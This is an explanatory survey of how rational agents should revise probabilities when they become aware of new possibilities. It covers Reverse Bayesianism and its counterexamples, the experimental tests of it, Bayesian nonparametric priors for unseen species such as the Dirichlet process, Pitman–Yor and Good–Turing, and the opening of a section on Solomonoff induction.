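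In all these cases the rule fixes only the ratios among the probabilities of old possibilities. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that it doesn't determine how probable the new ones are. In *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) partly determine those probabilities by assuming that the outcome of one act is statistically independent of the outcome of any other.

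Suppose a company sells two products. It has always assumed that product A is safe, and it gives product B a 40% chance of being harmful. It then discovers that A may be harmful too, with a probability of 10%.

| Product A | Product B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Safe | Harmful | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Harmful | Safe | 0 | 0.06 |
| Harmful | Harmful | 0 | 0.04 |

Reverse Bayesianism requires the first two rows to stay in the ratio 3:2. Independence then divides the remaining 0.1 in the same ratio. The company still needs another source for the figure of 0.1. Independence is also often false. In one of Chakravarty and colleagues' examples, the risk of catching HIV from shared needles and the risk from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is, so someone who discovers one risk would also need to know how it is correlated with the other.

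The 2020 sequel relaxes the rule. The athlete considers two states equally likely. In one, the painkiller gets him ready by next month, and in the other, it makes no difference and he has to wait until next year. He then discovers that it is highly addictive. He now thinks that taking it might stop him from ever competing again, and that it can't get him ready by next month. The original rule doesn't allow a state's probability to drop to zero, so Karni and colleagues require fixed ratios only among states that the agent considers possible both before and after the discovery. Only one of the athlete's two original states is still possible, so there is no ratio to preserve.

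They defend this exception by arguing that evidence can refute or support a hypothesis but never prove it. This is an odd basis for an exception, because ordinary evidence usually shifts the odds between two hypotheses without refuting either.

### New possibilities that bear on old ones

Steele and Stefánsson give three examples in which a rational agent breaks the rule. In one, physicists before Einstein could already ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving, but they had not thought of special relativity. When they became aware of the theory and accepted it, their confidence that the measured speed is always the same rose relative to their confidence that it varies.

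Suppose you see your partner entering your best friend's house on an evening when she told you she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends, putting the odds at 9:1. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had never occurred to you. If you give the party a probability of 1/2, and take it to mean that they are only friends, the probability of an affair falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and that of friendship rises from 0.1 to 0.55.

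In this version of the case, the odds are still 9:1 on the supposition that there is no party. Steele and Stefánsson call the general principle *Awareness Rigidity*. Under this principle, on the supposition that one of the possibilities the agent already had in mind is true, every old probability should be what it was. They think defenders of the ratio rule really had this principle in mind.

Their remaining example is a refinement, and there this weaker principle fails too. The filmgoer notices that the language may be easy or hard. She knows that the owner of the cinema is a rather simple-minded man, and she associates easy language with thrillers. Suppose that she thought thrillers and comedies equally likely, and that she now gives "easy" a probability of 0.8. She thinks a thriller 70% likely if the language is easy and 30% likely if it is hard. Then

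P⁺(thriller) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

The odds have moved from 50:50 to 62:38. To keep them level, she would have to give up one of her other opinions. If she kept her two estimates for thrillers, for example, she would have to consider easy and hard language equally likely, whatever she thinks of the owner. Awareness Rigidity doesn't help. Refinement adds nothing outside the old possibilities, so the principle requires her to leave "thriller" at exactly 1/2. The 2020 version of Reverse Bayesianism has the same result, because thrillers and comedies both remain possible.

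Steele and Stefánsson conclude that an agent need not hold any part of its old probabilities fixed. They still think the ratio rule describes what happens when the new possibility is irrelevant to the two old ones. Thinking of dramas, for instance, gives the filmgoer no reason to change her odds on French against German. But this restriction makes the rule much less useful as guidance, because the agent has to judge whether the new possibility is relevant before applying it.

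### The other tenant and the other tails

Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021) gives a different kind of counterexample, in which the rule leaves no probability for the new possibility. You are staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give "it is the landlord" and "it is Bob" a probability of 1/2 each. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so "it is a tenant" also gets 1/2. Then you realize that there may be another tenant.

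The landlord and "a tenant" exclude each other and cover every case, so the rule keeps both at 1/2. The landlord and Bob also exclude each other, and their odds were even, so Bob must stay at 1/2, which leaves a probability of zero for the other tenant.

Preserving the odds between the landlord and Bob, and letting "a tenant" become more probable, could repair this case, but Mahtani's second case shows that it doesn't work as a general policy. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so "heads", "tails" and "lion" each have a probability of 1/2. You then become aware that some ten-pence coins show Stonehenge instead. You should plainly keep heads and tails equally probable and take the probability of Stonehenge from the lion alone, which changes the odds between heads and lion.

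| Proposition | Before | After, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Another tenant | none | 0.2 |
| A tenant (Bob or another) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lion | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Stonehenge | none | 0.1 |
| Tails (either picture) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two cases have the same logical structure and starting probabilities but call for opposite treatment, so no restriction on the rule that depends only on structure and probabilities can get both right. In an earlier draft, Steele and Stefánsson proposed a restriction that gives the wrong answer for the coin. It treats a new possibility as irrelevant to any two old propositions that both exclude it. Heads and the lion both exclude Stonehenge, so they would have to stay equally likely, and giving Stonehenge any positive probability would make tails more likely than heads.

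Mahtani thinks the description of the agent leaves out attitudes to possibilities the agent has not yet considered. If you discovered that there really is another tenant on your first visit to what looks like shared accommodation, you would hardly be surprised, but you would be astonished if you had often stayed in the flat with two close friends who never mentioned anyone else. The thought had not crossed your mind in either case, so Mahtani infers from the difference in surprise that you already had some attitude to it, namely a disposition to react or bet in certain ways. Such background attitudes would also explain why you treat the coin and the flat differently.

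If the filmgoer had such attitudes to easy and hard language all along, and they were coherent and matched her later opinions, then her credence in "thriller" should have been 0.62 from the start, and her move from 0.5 would be a correction. Mahtani leaves open whether this makes the filmgoer irrational. She notes that people often change their minds by thinking, with no new evidence, which is a problem for Bayesians in general that she doesn't claim to solve. Her account covers only ordinary cases like these, not radically new concepts.

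### Attempts to save the rule

Defenders of Reverse Bayesianism could reply that the old propositions have changed. Before Einstein, "light always has the same measured speed" was a claim within one set of physical theories. Afterwards, the same words expressed a different claim, which could also be true in the way special relativity describes. If so, the physicists never changed the odds between two old propositions. Steele and Stefánsson find this reply ad hoc, because the theory is supposed to describe the agent's own point of view, and to the agent the question about light looks the same. Mahtani adds that if every growth in awareness replaces all the propositions, the rule never applies to anything.

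A defender could also say that the filmgoer is just correcting sloppy reasoning. She already knew what the owner was like, so she should have expected a simple film, and therefore a thriller. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she had not realised that a film could be simple in its language. She knew most of what the inference required, but she could not complete it until she noticed the new possibility.

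The most interesting reply divides the change into two steps. The agent first becomes aware of new possibilities, which leaves the ratios between her old probabilities unchanged, and then she learns something. The film example can fit this description. In the first step she splits every possibility and gives "easy" and "hard" equal probability overall, so "thriller" stays at 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. In the second she raises "easy" to 0.8 and keeps her probabilities for "thriller" given each level, which raises "thriller" to 0.62. Bayesians have a rule for this second step, *Jeffrey conditioning*, which covers evidence that changes some probabilities without making anything certain.

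Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing prompts the second step. The agent hasn't seen or heard anything since she thought of the language level, so the step would be spontaneous learning, which is hard to justify. Mahtani points out a more basic difficulty for the other tenant, which is that if the rule forces the new possibility to start with probability zero, no later conditioning can raise it.

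Whether there are two steps may matter in practice. Karni and colleagues consider an athlete who first learns only that the painkiller could end his career, and later realises that it can't get him ready by next month. If he has to decide before that realisation, he may still take it. They suggest an experiment that measures people's odds immediately after a discovery and again after a delay. In the film example, odds of 50:50 that later moved to 62:38 would support the two-step description, at least as an account of how people think.

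*Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) divides the stages differently. The agent must first settle which propositions in its new state of awareness are the same as which old ones, a stage Roussos calls *awareness revision*. It then assigns probabilities in a second stage, *belief extension*, to which a reformulated Reverse Bayesianism applies. The agent should match propositions conservatively, to preserve its earlier reasoning about how they fit together. The old "tails" naturally matches the new "tails" in the coin case, and the old "Bob" naturally matches the new "Bob" in the flat, so the rule can give different answers in the two cases.

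This is a promising answer to Mahtani, whose cases depend on propositions that only seemed equivalent. It works less well for the film example. There was no initial confusion about thrillers or comedies, so a conservative agent would presumably match each genre with itself, and the rule would then keep the odds at 50:50. To reach 62:38, Roussos would need either a further step of learning or an unusual way of matching the old genres with the new ones.

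### When the old probabilities lose their authority

Pettigrew asks what the standard arguments for conditioning imply when an agent becomes aware of new possibilities without receiving any evidence. He examines six of these arguments and finds that they lead to three different conclusions.

Two of the arguments favor the plan for changing one's probabilities that has the highest expected value, measured in practical benefit or in accuracy. Calculating expected value requires probabilities for what the agent might learn. But an agent can't assign probabilities to the specific ways its awareness might grow, because it would already have to be aware of the new possibilities to consider them. The expected values are therefore undefined, and the arguments permit any change, including a move to 62:38.

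Pettigrew uses two arguments that an agent should avoid plans that guarantee a loss of money or accuracy. He concludes that the agent's old probabilities must be a weighted average of the ones she might move to. If a filmgoer would go from 0.5 to 0.62 on noticing the language level, some other discovery would have to take her below 0.5, for instance to 0.38. But a plan can always include such an offsetting change, at least in theory, so the requirement doesn't rule out any particular change.

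The remaining two arguments use the old probabilities to judge the new ones directly. After a refinement, the old probabilities always come out as the best available when they are used to calculate the expected values, so the filmgoer should stay at 50:50. These arguments don't work after an expansion either, because the old probabilities don't cover all the cases and so can't be used to calculate an expected value.

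Pettigrew rejects the 50:50 verdict with his own counterexample. Someone thinks Jan is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, then learns that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. He has no information about how common any of these views are, so he gives each of the four a probability of 1/4, which raises the probability that Jan is a liberal from 1/3 to 1/2. Pettigrew considers this reasonable. The example is weaker than the film one because it depends on giving the four labels equal weight. The same policy would wrongly lower the coin's probability of heads to 1/3 when someone mentioned Stonehenge.

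His explanation doesn't depend on that example, though. An agent can use its old probabilities to judge new ones only while the old ones have what he calls "normative authority" for it, and they have that only while the agent still sees the world through them. Noticing a new possibility may lead the agent to realise that it would have started with different probabilities if it had thought of that possibility earlier. The effect is usually local. Discovering a new political category may unsettle someone's opinions about Jan, but not about how many white rhinos are left in the wild. New evidence has this effect less often, because people have usually considered beforehand that they might learn it.

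Both answers are therefore permissible in the film example. If the filmgoer still trusts her original odds, she should stay at 50:50, and if noticing the language level has made her doubt them, she may move to 62:38. Pettigrew treats when old probabilities lose their authority as a matter of psychology that no norm settles. His account is so permissive that someone who abandons good odds because of an irrelevant new possibility has done nothing wrong by its standards.

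One objection is that changing one's mind without evidence adds avoidable inaccuracy. Measured by squared error, probabilities of 0.5 and then 0.62 for "thriller" give a total error of about 0.394 if the film is a thriller and 0.634 if it is not. Holding 0.56 at both times would have given 0.387 and 0.627, which is better in either case. Pettigrew replies that by the later time the agent can no longer choose 0.56 for both. She can only stay at 0.5, which will be more accurate if the film is a comedy, or move to 0.62, which will be more accurate if it is a thriller.

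### Doubts about one's own prior

In *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (2025), the economist Burkhard Schipper shows that slight doubt about its prior is enough to make an agent appear to violate Reverse Bayesianism. The agent has several candidate priors, assigns a probability to each, and acts on the most probable one. When its awareness grows, it extends every candidate according to Reverse Bayesianism. It keeps each candidate's total probability the same, divides it among that candidate's possible extensions, and acts on the most probable extension overall.

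Suppose that the filmgoer is 90% confident in a prior that makes thrillers and comedies equally likely, and 10% confident in one that makes thrillers twice as likely as comedies. She acts on the more probable prior, so she treats the two genres as equally likely. Then she notices the language level, and must extend each prior by dividing its probability between easy and hard. If she considers ten extensions of the first prior and finds them equally good, each gets 9%. If she considers only one extension of the second, it gets the full 10% and becomes the most probable. Her working probability for "thriller" rises from 1/2 to 2/3, even though each extension preserved the ratios of its own prior. (The extension that Schipper prints for the second prior shifts its odds from 2:1 to 3:1, but the example also works with one that keeps them at 2:1.) With a thousand extensions of the first prior,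 the same thing can happen to someone who started out 99.9% confident in it.

Schipper offers this as a generalisation of Reverse Bayesianism that suits ideas which transform a person's outlook. It could produce odds of 62:38 for the film if a prior with those odds were among the candidates. But the jump happens because the agent counts extensions separately and then ignores all but one, not because of anything about the cinema's owner or thrillers. If the filmgoer averaged over her priors, as Bayesians normally do, she would give "thriller" a probability of about 0.517 both before and after. Schipper grants that picking the single most probable prior makes the procedure somewhat non-Bayesian.

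### One fixed space of possibilities

All of this assumes that refinement and expansion are different, which de Canson denies. She argues that the agent's space of possibilities is fixed from the start and always includes a catch-all for whatever the agent hasn't thought of. The filmgoer who thinks of dramas splits "some other genre" into "drama" and "some further genre", just as she splits "thriller" into easy and hard thrillers. On this view, growing in awareness always means becoming better able to tell possibilities apart.

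The new genre can take its probability from the catch-all, as new hypotheses do in open-minded Bayesianism. The view also removes some of the puzzles about identity. Every old proposition remains in the space, so the agent doesn't have to decide which new propositions to match it with. "Tails" was never the same proposition as "lion", because the fixed space always contained the possibility of tails without a lion.

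Steele and Stefánsson considered this approach before de Canson's paper appeared, and called it more elegant than their own. They rejected it because an agent could understand "everything else" only by grasping some universal set of possibilities, which by assumption it can't describe. They accept that an agent may have a catch-all in mind, but not that rationality requires one. An agent convinced that every film must be a thriller or a comedy is also a problem for de Canson's view. She classifies this conviction as a logical mistake, and so as part of the familiar problem that Bayesian theory requires agents to know all logical truths.

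De Canson takes no side on what the probabilities should be, so her view is compatible with both 50:50 and 62:38 for the film. But her view makes the film case more important, because if all awareness growth is refinement, a defender of fixed ratios can't set the case aside as a special kind of growth.

### How people respond to the unforeseen

*Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether people follow the rule. An earlier version, *Reverse Bayesianism*, describes two pre-registered experiments in which something happened that participants had no reason to foresee. The experiments tested whether participants then kept the same relative likelihoods for the events they already knew about.

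When the new situation still contained elements of the old one, Becker and colleagues found no systematic departure from Reverse Bayesianism. Individual participants may not have kept the ratios exactly, but their errors followed no consistent pattern. When the whole regime might have changed, participants eventually dropped their old model for a completely different one. This roughly fits Pettigrew's and Schipper's accounts, in which a big enough surprise can discredit the old probabilities. The earlier version also reports that participants didn't seem to expect an unknown event when it was reasonably unforeseeable. If so, they were not reserving much probability for a catch-all.

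Schipper mentions a related 2017 study in which he and a colleague tested whether people's attitudes to risk changed after they became aware of additional outcomes in a lottery. They could not reject the hypothesis that those attitudes stay the same, as Karni and Vierø had assumed. But extra lottery outcomes are a mild surprise and carry no information about the outcomes people already knew, whereas the filmgoer's odds changed because easy language gave her information about thrillers.

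## Priors that reserve probability for kinds not yet seen

Reverse Bayesianism fixes the ratios among the probabilities of an agent's old possibilities but does not determine how probable a new one should be. In some problems the agent can calculate that probability too. Suppose a naturalist in unfamiliar country notes the species of every animal she meets and wants to know how probable it is that the next animal belongs to a species she has never seen. Statisticians call this the *sampling-of-species problem*. It also arises with words, and two statisticians used methods for solving it to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew.

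### De Morgan's extra category

The classical answer to questions about the next observation is Laplace's rule. If there are t possible species, and nⱼ of the N animals so far belonged to species j, the next animal belongs to species j with probability (nⱼ + 1)/(N + t). The rule assumes that the list of t species is complete. In 1838 the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan dropped this assumption by adding one more category, for everything not on the list:

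P(species j) = (nⱼ + 1) / (N + t + 1)

P(a new species) = 1 / (N + t + 1)

Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, describes an urn that produces these probabilities. It starts with one black ball and a ball of a different colour for each known species. Someone draws a ball at random and returns it with an extra ball. The extra ball has the same colour if the drawn ball was coloured, and a new colour if it was black. If the naturalist starts with no known species, the probability that the next animal belongs to a new species is 1/(N + 1) after N animals.

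De Morgan's reasons for the rule are unclear, and it looks arbitrary. Why add one black ball and not five?

### Patterns without names

A naturalist who has never conceived of a panda can still have a prior for "the third animal will be of the same species as the first, and the second will be different", though not for "the third animal will be a panda". If she then meets a crow, a panda, a crow and a lizard, she sorts the observation times into the groups {1, 3}, {2} and {4}. Zabell proposes giving probabilities to such groupings, which mathematicians call *partitions*, without naming the species.

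He also assumes symmetry, meaning that the order of the observations doesn't matter. The partition {1, 3}, {2}, {4} is then as probable as {1}, {2, 4}, {3}, because each has one group of two and two groups of one. A random partition with this property is called *exchangeable*. The assumption is reasonable if the naturalist keeps sampling the same population in the same way, but not if she walks out of a forest into a desert as she samples.

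In 1978 the mathematician John Kingman proved that an agent with exchangeable probabilities reasons as if the population had fixed but unknown proportions, with one share for the most common species, another for the second most common, and so on. The population may also include a remainder of species so rare that each turns up only once, however long the agent looks. So the naturalist needs a prior over these shares, and she can have one without knowing which species is the most common.

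One such prior leads back to De Morgan. Start with t named species and a version of Laplace's rule that adds a small number a to each count, where Laplace added 1:

P(species j) = (nⱼ + a) / (N + ta)

Now let t grow without limit while a shrinks, keeping their product fixed at θ. The probability of a species already seen approaches nⱼ/(N + θ). The probability of each unseen species approaches zero, but their number grows fast enough that their total probability approaches θ/(N + θ). With θ = 1, this is De Morgan's rule for someone who starts with no list.

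Zabell calls this the canonical "ignorance prior" for partitions. That seems too generous, because the symmetry allows many other priors, and ignorance doesn't require θ to equal 1. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, identifies the further assumptions in terms of how an agent would bet. The agent must give a new species probability θ/(N + θ), for some θ, if it treats the order as irrelevant, rules out no partition, bets on a known species based only on how often it has appeared and how many animals have been seen, and bets on a new species based only on the number of animals seen. De Morgan's rule is the case θ = 1, in which the agent, after seeing one animal, gives probability 1/2 to the next being a new species.

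Schipper also shows that this agent obeys Reverse Bayesianism, which exchangeability alone does not guarantee.

### The Chinese restaurant

Probability theorists usually describe De Morgan's urn as a *Chinese restaurant process*. Customers enter a restaurant with an unlimited number of tables, and each table stands for a kind. After n customers have sat down, the next one joins a table that has nⱼ people with probability nⱼ/(n + α) and opens a new table with probability

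α / (n + α)

α, the same quantity as θ above, is the *concentration parameter*. To make the kinds describable, the agent gives each new table a label drawn at random from a *base distribution* H. If the kinds are species of beetle and the label is a typical length, then H gives the probability the agent assigns to each length for a species it hasn't seen.

The prior behind these predictions is the *Dirichlet process*, a prior over probability distributions that Thomas Ferguson introduced in 1973. We can picture a draw from it as breaking a stick of length 1. We break off a random fraction and assign it to a label drawn from H, then break off a random fraction of what is left for a second label, and continue forever. The lengths of the pieces are the shares of infinitely many kinds.

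The *Pitman–Yor process* adds a second parameter σ, between 0 and 1. If the agent has seen K kinds, then

P(new kind) = (θ + σK) / (n + θ)

P(known kind j) = (nⱼ − σ) / (n + θ)

With σ = 0, this is the Dirichlet process. With a positive σ, each discovery makes the agent expect more discoveries. Pitman (1995) worked out the theory of the partitions involved in *Exchangeable and partially exchangeable random partitions*. The two processes differ greatly over a long run. An agent using a Dirichlet process with α = 1 expects seven or eight kinds among 1,000 observations and about 14 among a million, while one using a Pitman–Yor process with θ = 1 and σ = 0.5 expects about 69 and about 2,250.

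### A thousand animals

Suppose the naturalist has observed 1,000 animals of 70 species, and has seen 35 of those species exactly once. How likely is the next animal to belong to a new species?

| Method | Probability of a new species |
|---|---|
| Dirichlet process, α = 1 (De Morgan's rule) | 0.001 |
| Dirichlet process, α = 17 | 0.017 |
| Pitman–Yor process, θ = 1, σ = 0.5 | 0.036 |
| Good–Turing estimate | 0.035 |

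De Morgan's rule gives a very low answer because it doesn't depend on the variety she has found. It would still give 1/1,001 if all 1,000 animals had been crows. Setting α = 17 is a fairer test of the Dirichlet process, because it makes the expected number of species 70. But it also implies that only about 17 of them should have appeared exactly once, half as many as she found.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the *Good–Turing estimate* while breaking codes at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Turing had noticed that the numbers of species seen once, twice and so on are evidence about the species not yet seen. To estimate the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species, the naturalist divides the number of species she has seen once by the number of observations, here 35/1,000. Suppose she then meets one more animal, making 1,001. If the order doesn't matter, the last animal is as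 likely as any other to be the only one of its species. The chance that it is new therefore equals the expected proportion of the 1,001 animals that are the only one of their species, which she can estimate from the first 1,000. Beyond the condition that order doesn't matter, the argument requires no assumptions about how common the various species are.

Favaro, Nipoti and Teh (2014), in *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics*, explain why the Pitman–Yor answer is so close. Under this prior, as the sample grows, the share of species that have appeared exactly once approaches σ. With σ = 0.5, about 35 of 70 species should be singletons. So σK is close to the number of singletons, and in a large sample θ hardly matters:

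(θ + σK) / (n + θ) ≈ σK / n ≈ (number of singletons) / n

The agreement extends to species she already knows. The Good–Turing formula estimates the chance that the next animal belongs to one of the species seen once as twice the number of species seen *twice*, divided by n. The Pitman–Yor prior leads her to expect about nine species seen twice, which gives about 0.018. The prior's own formula multiplies the number of species seen once, 35, by (1 − 0.5)/1,001 and also gives about 0.018. *Exact Good-Turing characterization of the two-parameter Poisson-Dirichlet superpopulation model* (Cerquetti, 2019) shows that the two formulas match exactly at every sample size if the Good–Turing formula uses expected counts instead of observed ones.

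The two methods agree here because σ suits the data. If only 10 of the 70 species had been singletons, the Good–Turing estimate would fall to 0.01, while the Pitman–Yor estimate would stay at 0.036 until the naturalist revised σ. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022) explains that the Good–Turing estimate amounts to using a prior estimated from the sample.

But observed counts are erratic. If the naturalist has seen some species exactly six times and none exactly seven times, the estimate gives the species seen six times no chance of appearing next. Good recommended smoothing the counts, and the Pitman–Yor prior in effect does this.

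A prior also helps more with distant forecasts. Suppose she wants the chance of a new species after another 9,000 animals. The Pitman–Yor formula gives about 0.011. In 1956, Good and a colleague extended the older method to this problem with a sum whose terms alternate in sign. If she has seen nine species twice and four species three times, the first three terms are 0.035, −0.162 and 0.972. Favaro and colleagues note that such sums can give impossible answers once the further sample is larger than the original.

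### Mixtures that grow with the data

So far the naturalist could see which species each animal belonged to. But an agent often has only measurements, such as the lengths of some beetles, and doesn't know how many species the beetles come from. A *mixture model* treats each species as a component with its own distribution of lengths. A *Dirichlet process mixture* uses the Chinese restaurant process as a prior over which beetles belong together, so the agent doesn't have to fix the number of components in advance.

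When a beetle of length x arrives, the agent compares these weights:

existing component j: nⱼ × (probability density of x under component j)

new component: α × (density of x averaged over the base distribution)

Suppose the agent has assigned 99 beetles to one component, with a mean of 20 mm and a standard deviation of 1 mm. It believes other species have the same spread, and its base distribution for their means is a bell curve centred on 20 mm with a standard deviation of 10 mm. With α = 1, a beetle of 23 mm has an 8% chance of belonging to a new component. At 24 mm the chance is 73%, and at 25 mm it is over 99%. These judgements are provisional, because the agent has a posterior over all possible groupings, and later beetles may change how it groups the earlier ones.

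This agent can calculate the probability of the evidence if the truth is something new, because the base distribution specifies what new things are like. Salmon thought nobody could calculate this probability for a catch-all.

### When the posterior finds the true distribution

Priors of this kind are part of *Bayesian nonparametrics*, in which the number of parameters can grow with the data. They usually contain no grain of truth, because they spread probability so thinly that the true distribution by itself gets none. Convergence must therefore depend on a weaker condition.

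In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz found one that suffices for independent draws from a fixed distribution P₀. For every ε greater than zero, the prior must give positive probability to the set of distributions P with

D(P₀‖P) < ε

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In other words, the agent must give some probability to distributions as close to the truth as we like, with closeness measured by divergence. The posterior then concentrates around P₀. Statisticians call this *consistency*.

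Whether a prior gives positive probability to the neighbourhood of every distribution depends on how closeness is measured. By a weaker standard of closeness, a Dirichlet process with a broad enough base distribution does so. Priors with this property can still fail to converge on the truth, even with unlimited data. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman published the best-known examples in 1986.

Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, thinks many statisticians know of those examples but not their details, and wrongly suppose that only contrived priors fail. He gives a much simpler case that he found while reviewing someone's work. The analyst wanted to express ignorance about how far to trust a prior guess H, so put a prior on α.

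Under a Dirichlet process, the agent's forecast after n observations is a weighted average of H and the observed frequencies, where H has weight α/(α + n). This weight approaches zero as n grows if α is fixed, but not necessarily if the agent estimates α from the data. Every distribution drawn from a Dirichlet process puts all its probability on separate points, so it should produce exact repeats. Measurements on a continuous scale never repeat exactly. The agent treats the lack of repeats as evidence that α is very large, and its estimate of α can grow as fast as n.

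The posterior's limit depends on how quickly the prior on α falls off. With an exponential prior whose mean is 1, the posterior converges to a blend of 68% truth and 32% H as the data accumulate. With a half-Cauchy prior, which falls off much more slowly, it converges to H itself, as if the agent had ignored the data. With a half-normal prior, which falls off faster than an exponential, it converges to the truth. Schwartz's theorem doesn't apply to any of these priors, because the divergence between a continuous truth and a discrete distribution is infinite. Dirichlet process mixtures avoid this failure because each component is a smooth distribution.

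### Miscounting the kinds

Dirichlet process mixtures estimate the overall distribution of the data very well. Biologists have also used them to count populations. One program built on them groups animals by their genes, and its developers demonstrated it on 216 impalas from two subspecies. These counts may influence conservation decisions, so it matters whether they approach the true number as data accumulate.

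Dirichlet process mixtures with a fixed α don't reliably learn the true number of clusters. In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, Miller and Harrison (2013) consider data from a single bell curve and an agent whose components are bell curves of exactly the right width. As the data accumulate, the agent's probability that they form one cluster goes to 0. In *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, from the same year, they prove that the probability of the true number never converges to 1 for Dirichlet and Pitman–Yor mixtures with many common types of component.

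The prior over groupings explains why. With α = 1, the probability that all n observations share a cluster is 1/n. The probability that one particular observation sits alone and the rest sit together is 1/(n(n − 1)). Any of the n observations could be the one alone, so these groupings have a total probability of 1/(n − 1), slightly more than the single cluster has. The data hardly favor the single cluster over them, since a point usually fits about as well in a cluster of its own. Adding the groupings that split off two points, three points and so on makes the total odds against a single cluster grow without limit.

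Miller and Harrison regard this as a misuse of the model, not a defect in it, because an agent with this prior is certain there are infinitely many components. If the number is finite but unknown, they recommend putting a prior on the number itself. But they expect any estimate of that number to be much less accurate when the model assumes the wrong shape for the components.

Most users give α a prior instead of fixing it. Miller and Harrison conjectured that the miscounting could still occur. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, prove that such a prior prevents it in some cases. When a large sample falls into only a few clusters, the agent infers that α is small, which makes extra clusters less probable. The odds of one superfluous cluster then shrink roughly in proportion to 1/ln n, and the agent's probability for the true number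 goes to 1.

A prior on α causes the failure in Linero's example but fixes it here because the agent infers different values of α from the data. Exact measurements without repeats raise its estimate of α, while observations that fall into a few clusters lower it.

This fix is known to work only under narrow conditions. The general theorem covers components that have a limited range and are too far apart to overlap. The agent must also know their exact shape, and Ascolani and colleagues expect that even a small error would probably make the number of clusters grow without limit. The proof also restricts the prior on α. In one example, it covers an exponential prior only if the mean is at most 1/38, although it also covers a uniform prior up to any fixed limit. Finally, 1/ln n shrinks slowly, falling only by half between a thousand and a million observations.

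For realistic samples, the inferred number of clusters still depends heavily on the agent's assumptions. In *Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, Lee (2026) found in simulations and applications that changing the prior on α could alter this number considerably, even when estimates for individual cases barely changed.

The miscount may not matter much for many purposes. Ascolani (2026), in *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures*, studies a fixed α and data with K true components. The number of clusters keeps growing, roughly as ln n, but the share of observations outside the K largest clusters shrinks towards zero. The extra clusters therefore have very little effect on an agent's predictions about the next beetle, though the agent will overcount if it has to report the number of species.

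### Is this real expansion?

An agent with one of these priors uses only ordinary conditioning, although it seems able, unlike a Bayesian with a fixed list, to give probabilities to things it never listed. The stick-breaking picture shows that its prior already covers every possible set of shares and labels for an infinite supply of kinds. Opening a new table is just a convenient way to calculate what that prior implies about the next observation, and it doesn't expand the agent's hypothesis space.

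The agent can consider only hypotheses that its base distribution can generate. In the beetle example, a new species can differ from the old ones only in its mean length. Suppose instead that there is only one species, and that a beetle's length depends on the temperature in which it grew up. The agent will add one component for cool valleys, another for warm ones and more for the places in between. Its forecasts of length may become excellent, but it will never consider temperature, because no draw from its base distribution is a hypothesis about temperature. A richer base distribution would allow more hypotheses, but even a prior over all computer programs fixes in advance what form a hypothesis can take.

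The case for calling this expansion is stronger when the agent uses no labels. Zabell's naturalist has no base distribution over animals. She has no opinion about pandas until she meets one, after which her rule gives the probability of meeting another. Schipper describes her possibilities as a growing list, which starts with only "something new" and gains an entry with each discovery. On this description, her awareness grows, as philosophers and economists use the term. She also avoids a common complaint about the catch-all, that nobody can say how probable it is, because she can calculate its probability from her own record of discoveries.

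Without a base distribution, however, she has a probability for "something new" but no prediction of what the new animal will weigh or eat, so no measurement can count for or against it. She must also start with the concept of belonging to the same species. Zabell reports that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had seen that such a relation could replace a list of kinds, but set the idea aside as too complicated. If two species look identical to her, she will record them as one kind however long she watches, and no rule about tables will give her a reason to look for a difference.

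The agent is probably best described as discovering new instances of a form it already has. This improves on a fixed list, and it may be enough for species, words or genes. These priors do not address whether an agent can rationally acquire a new form, which is a question about concepts.

The method would also be hard to extend to scientific theories, where the catch-all caused the most trouble. Schipper opens with the example of a research funder that wants to know whether the next result will be truly novel, and he suggests that the method could also help forecast dangerous inventions. The formulas assume that the order of discoveries does not matter. A naturalist can meet this condition by sampling the same forest in the same way each time, but in research one discovery often makes the next one possible. A physicist who applied the formulas to past theories would get a definite probability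 for "none of the above", but would have little reason to trust it.

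## Priors over all computable hypotheses, and partly specified hypotheses

An agent needs rules for adding hypotheses only if it starts without the true one. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer program can express, which seems to leave very little for a catch-all to cover. But no computer can calculate this prior's forecasts. A more recent approach uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world, so one can be true even if the whole world is too complicated for the agent.

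### Solomonoff's mixture over programs

Suppose the agent's observations form a sequence of bits. Take a computer that can run any program, and choose its program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A particular program of n bits then comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Solomonoff's probability for an opening x is the probability that the computer's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

The sum includes every program p that produces x, except those that only add bits to a program that already produces x. The agent forecasts by conditioning, so its probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) / M(x). Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains that this is equivalent to an ordinary Bayesian mixture whose hypotheses include every computable probability distribution. In the usual version, a hypothesis has a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest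 program that computes it, so ten extra bits make a hypothesis about a thousand times less probable.

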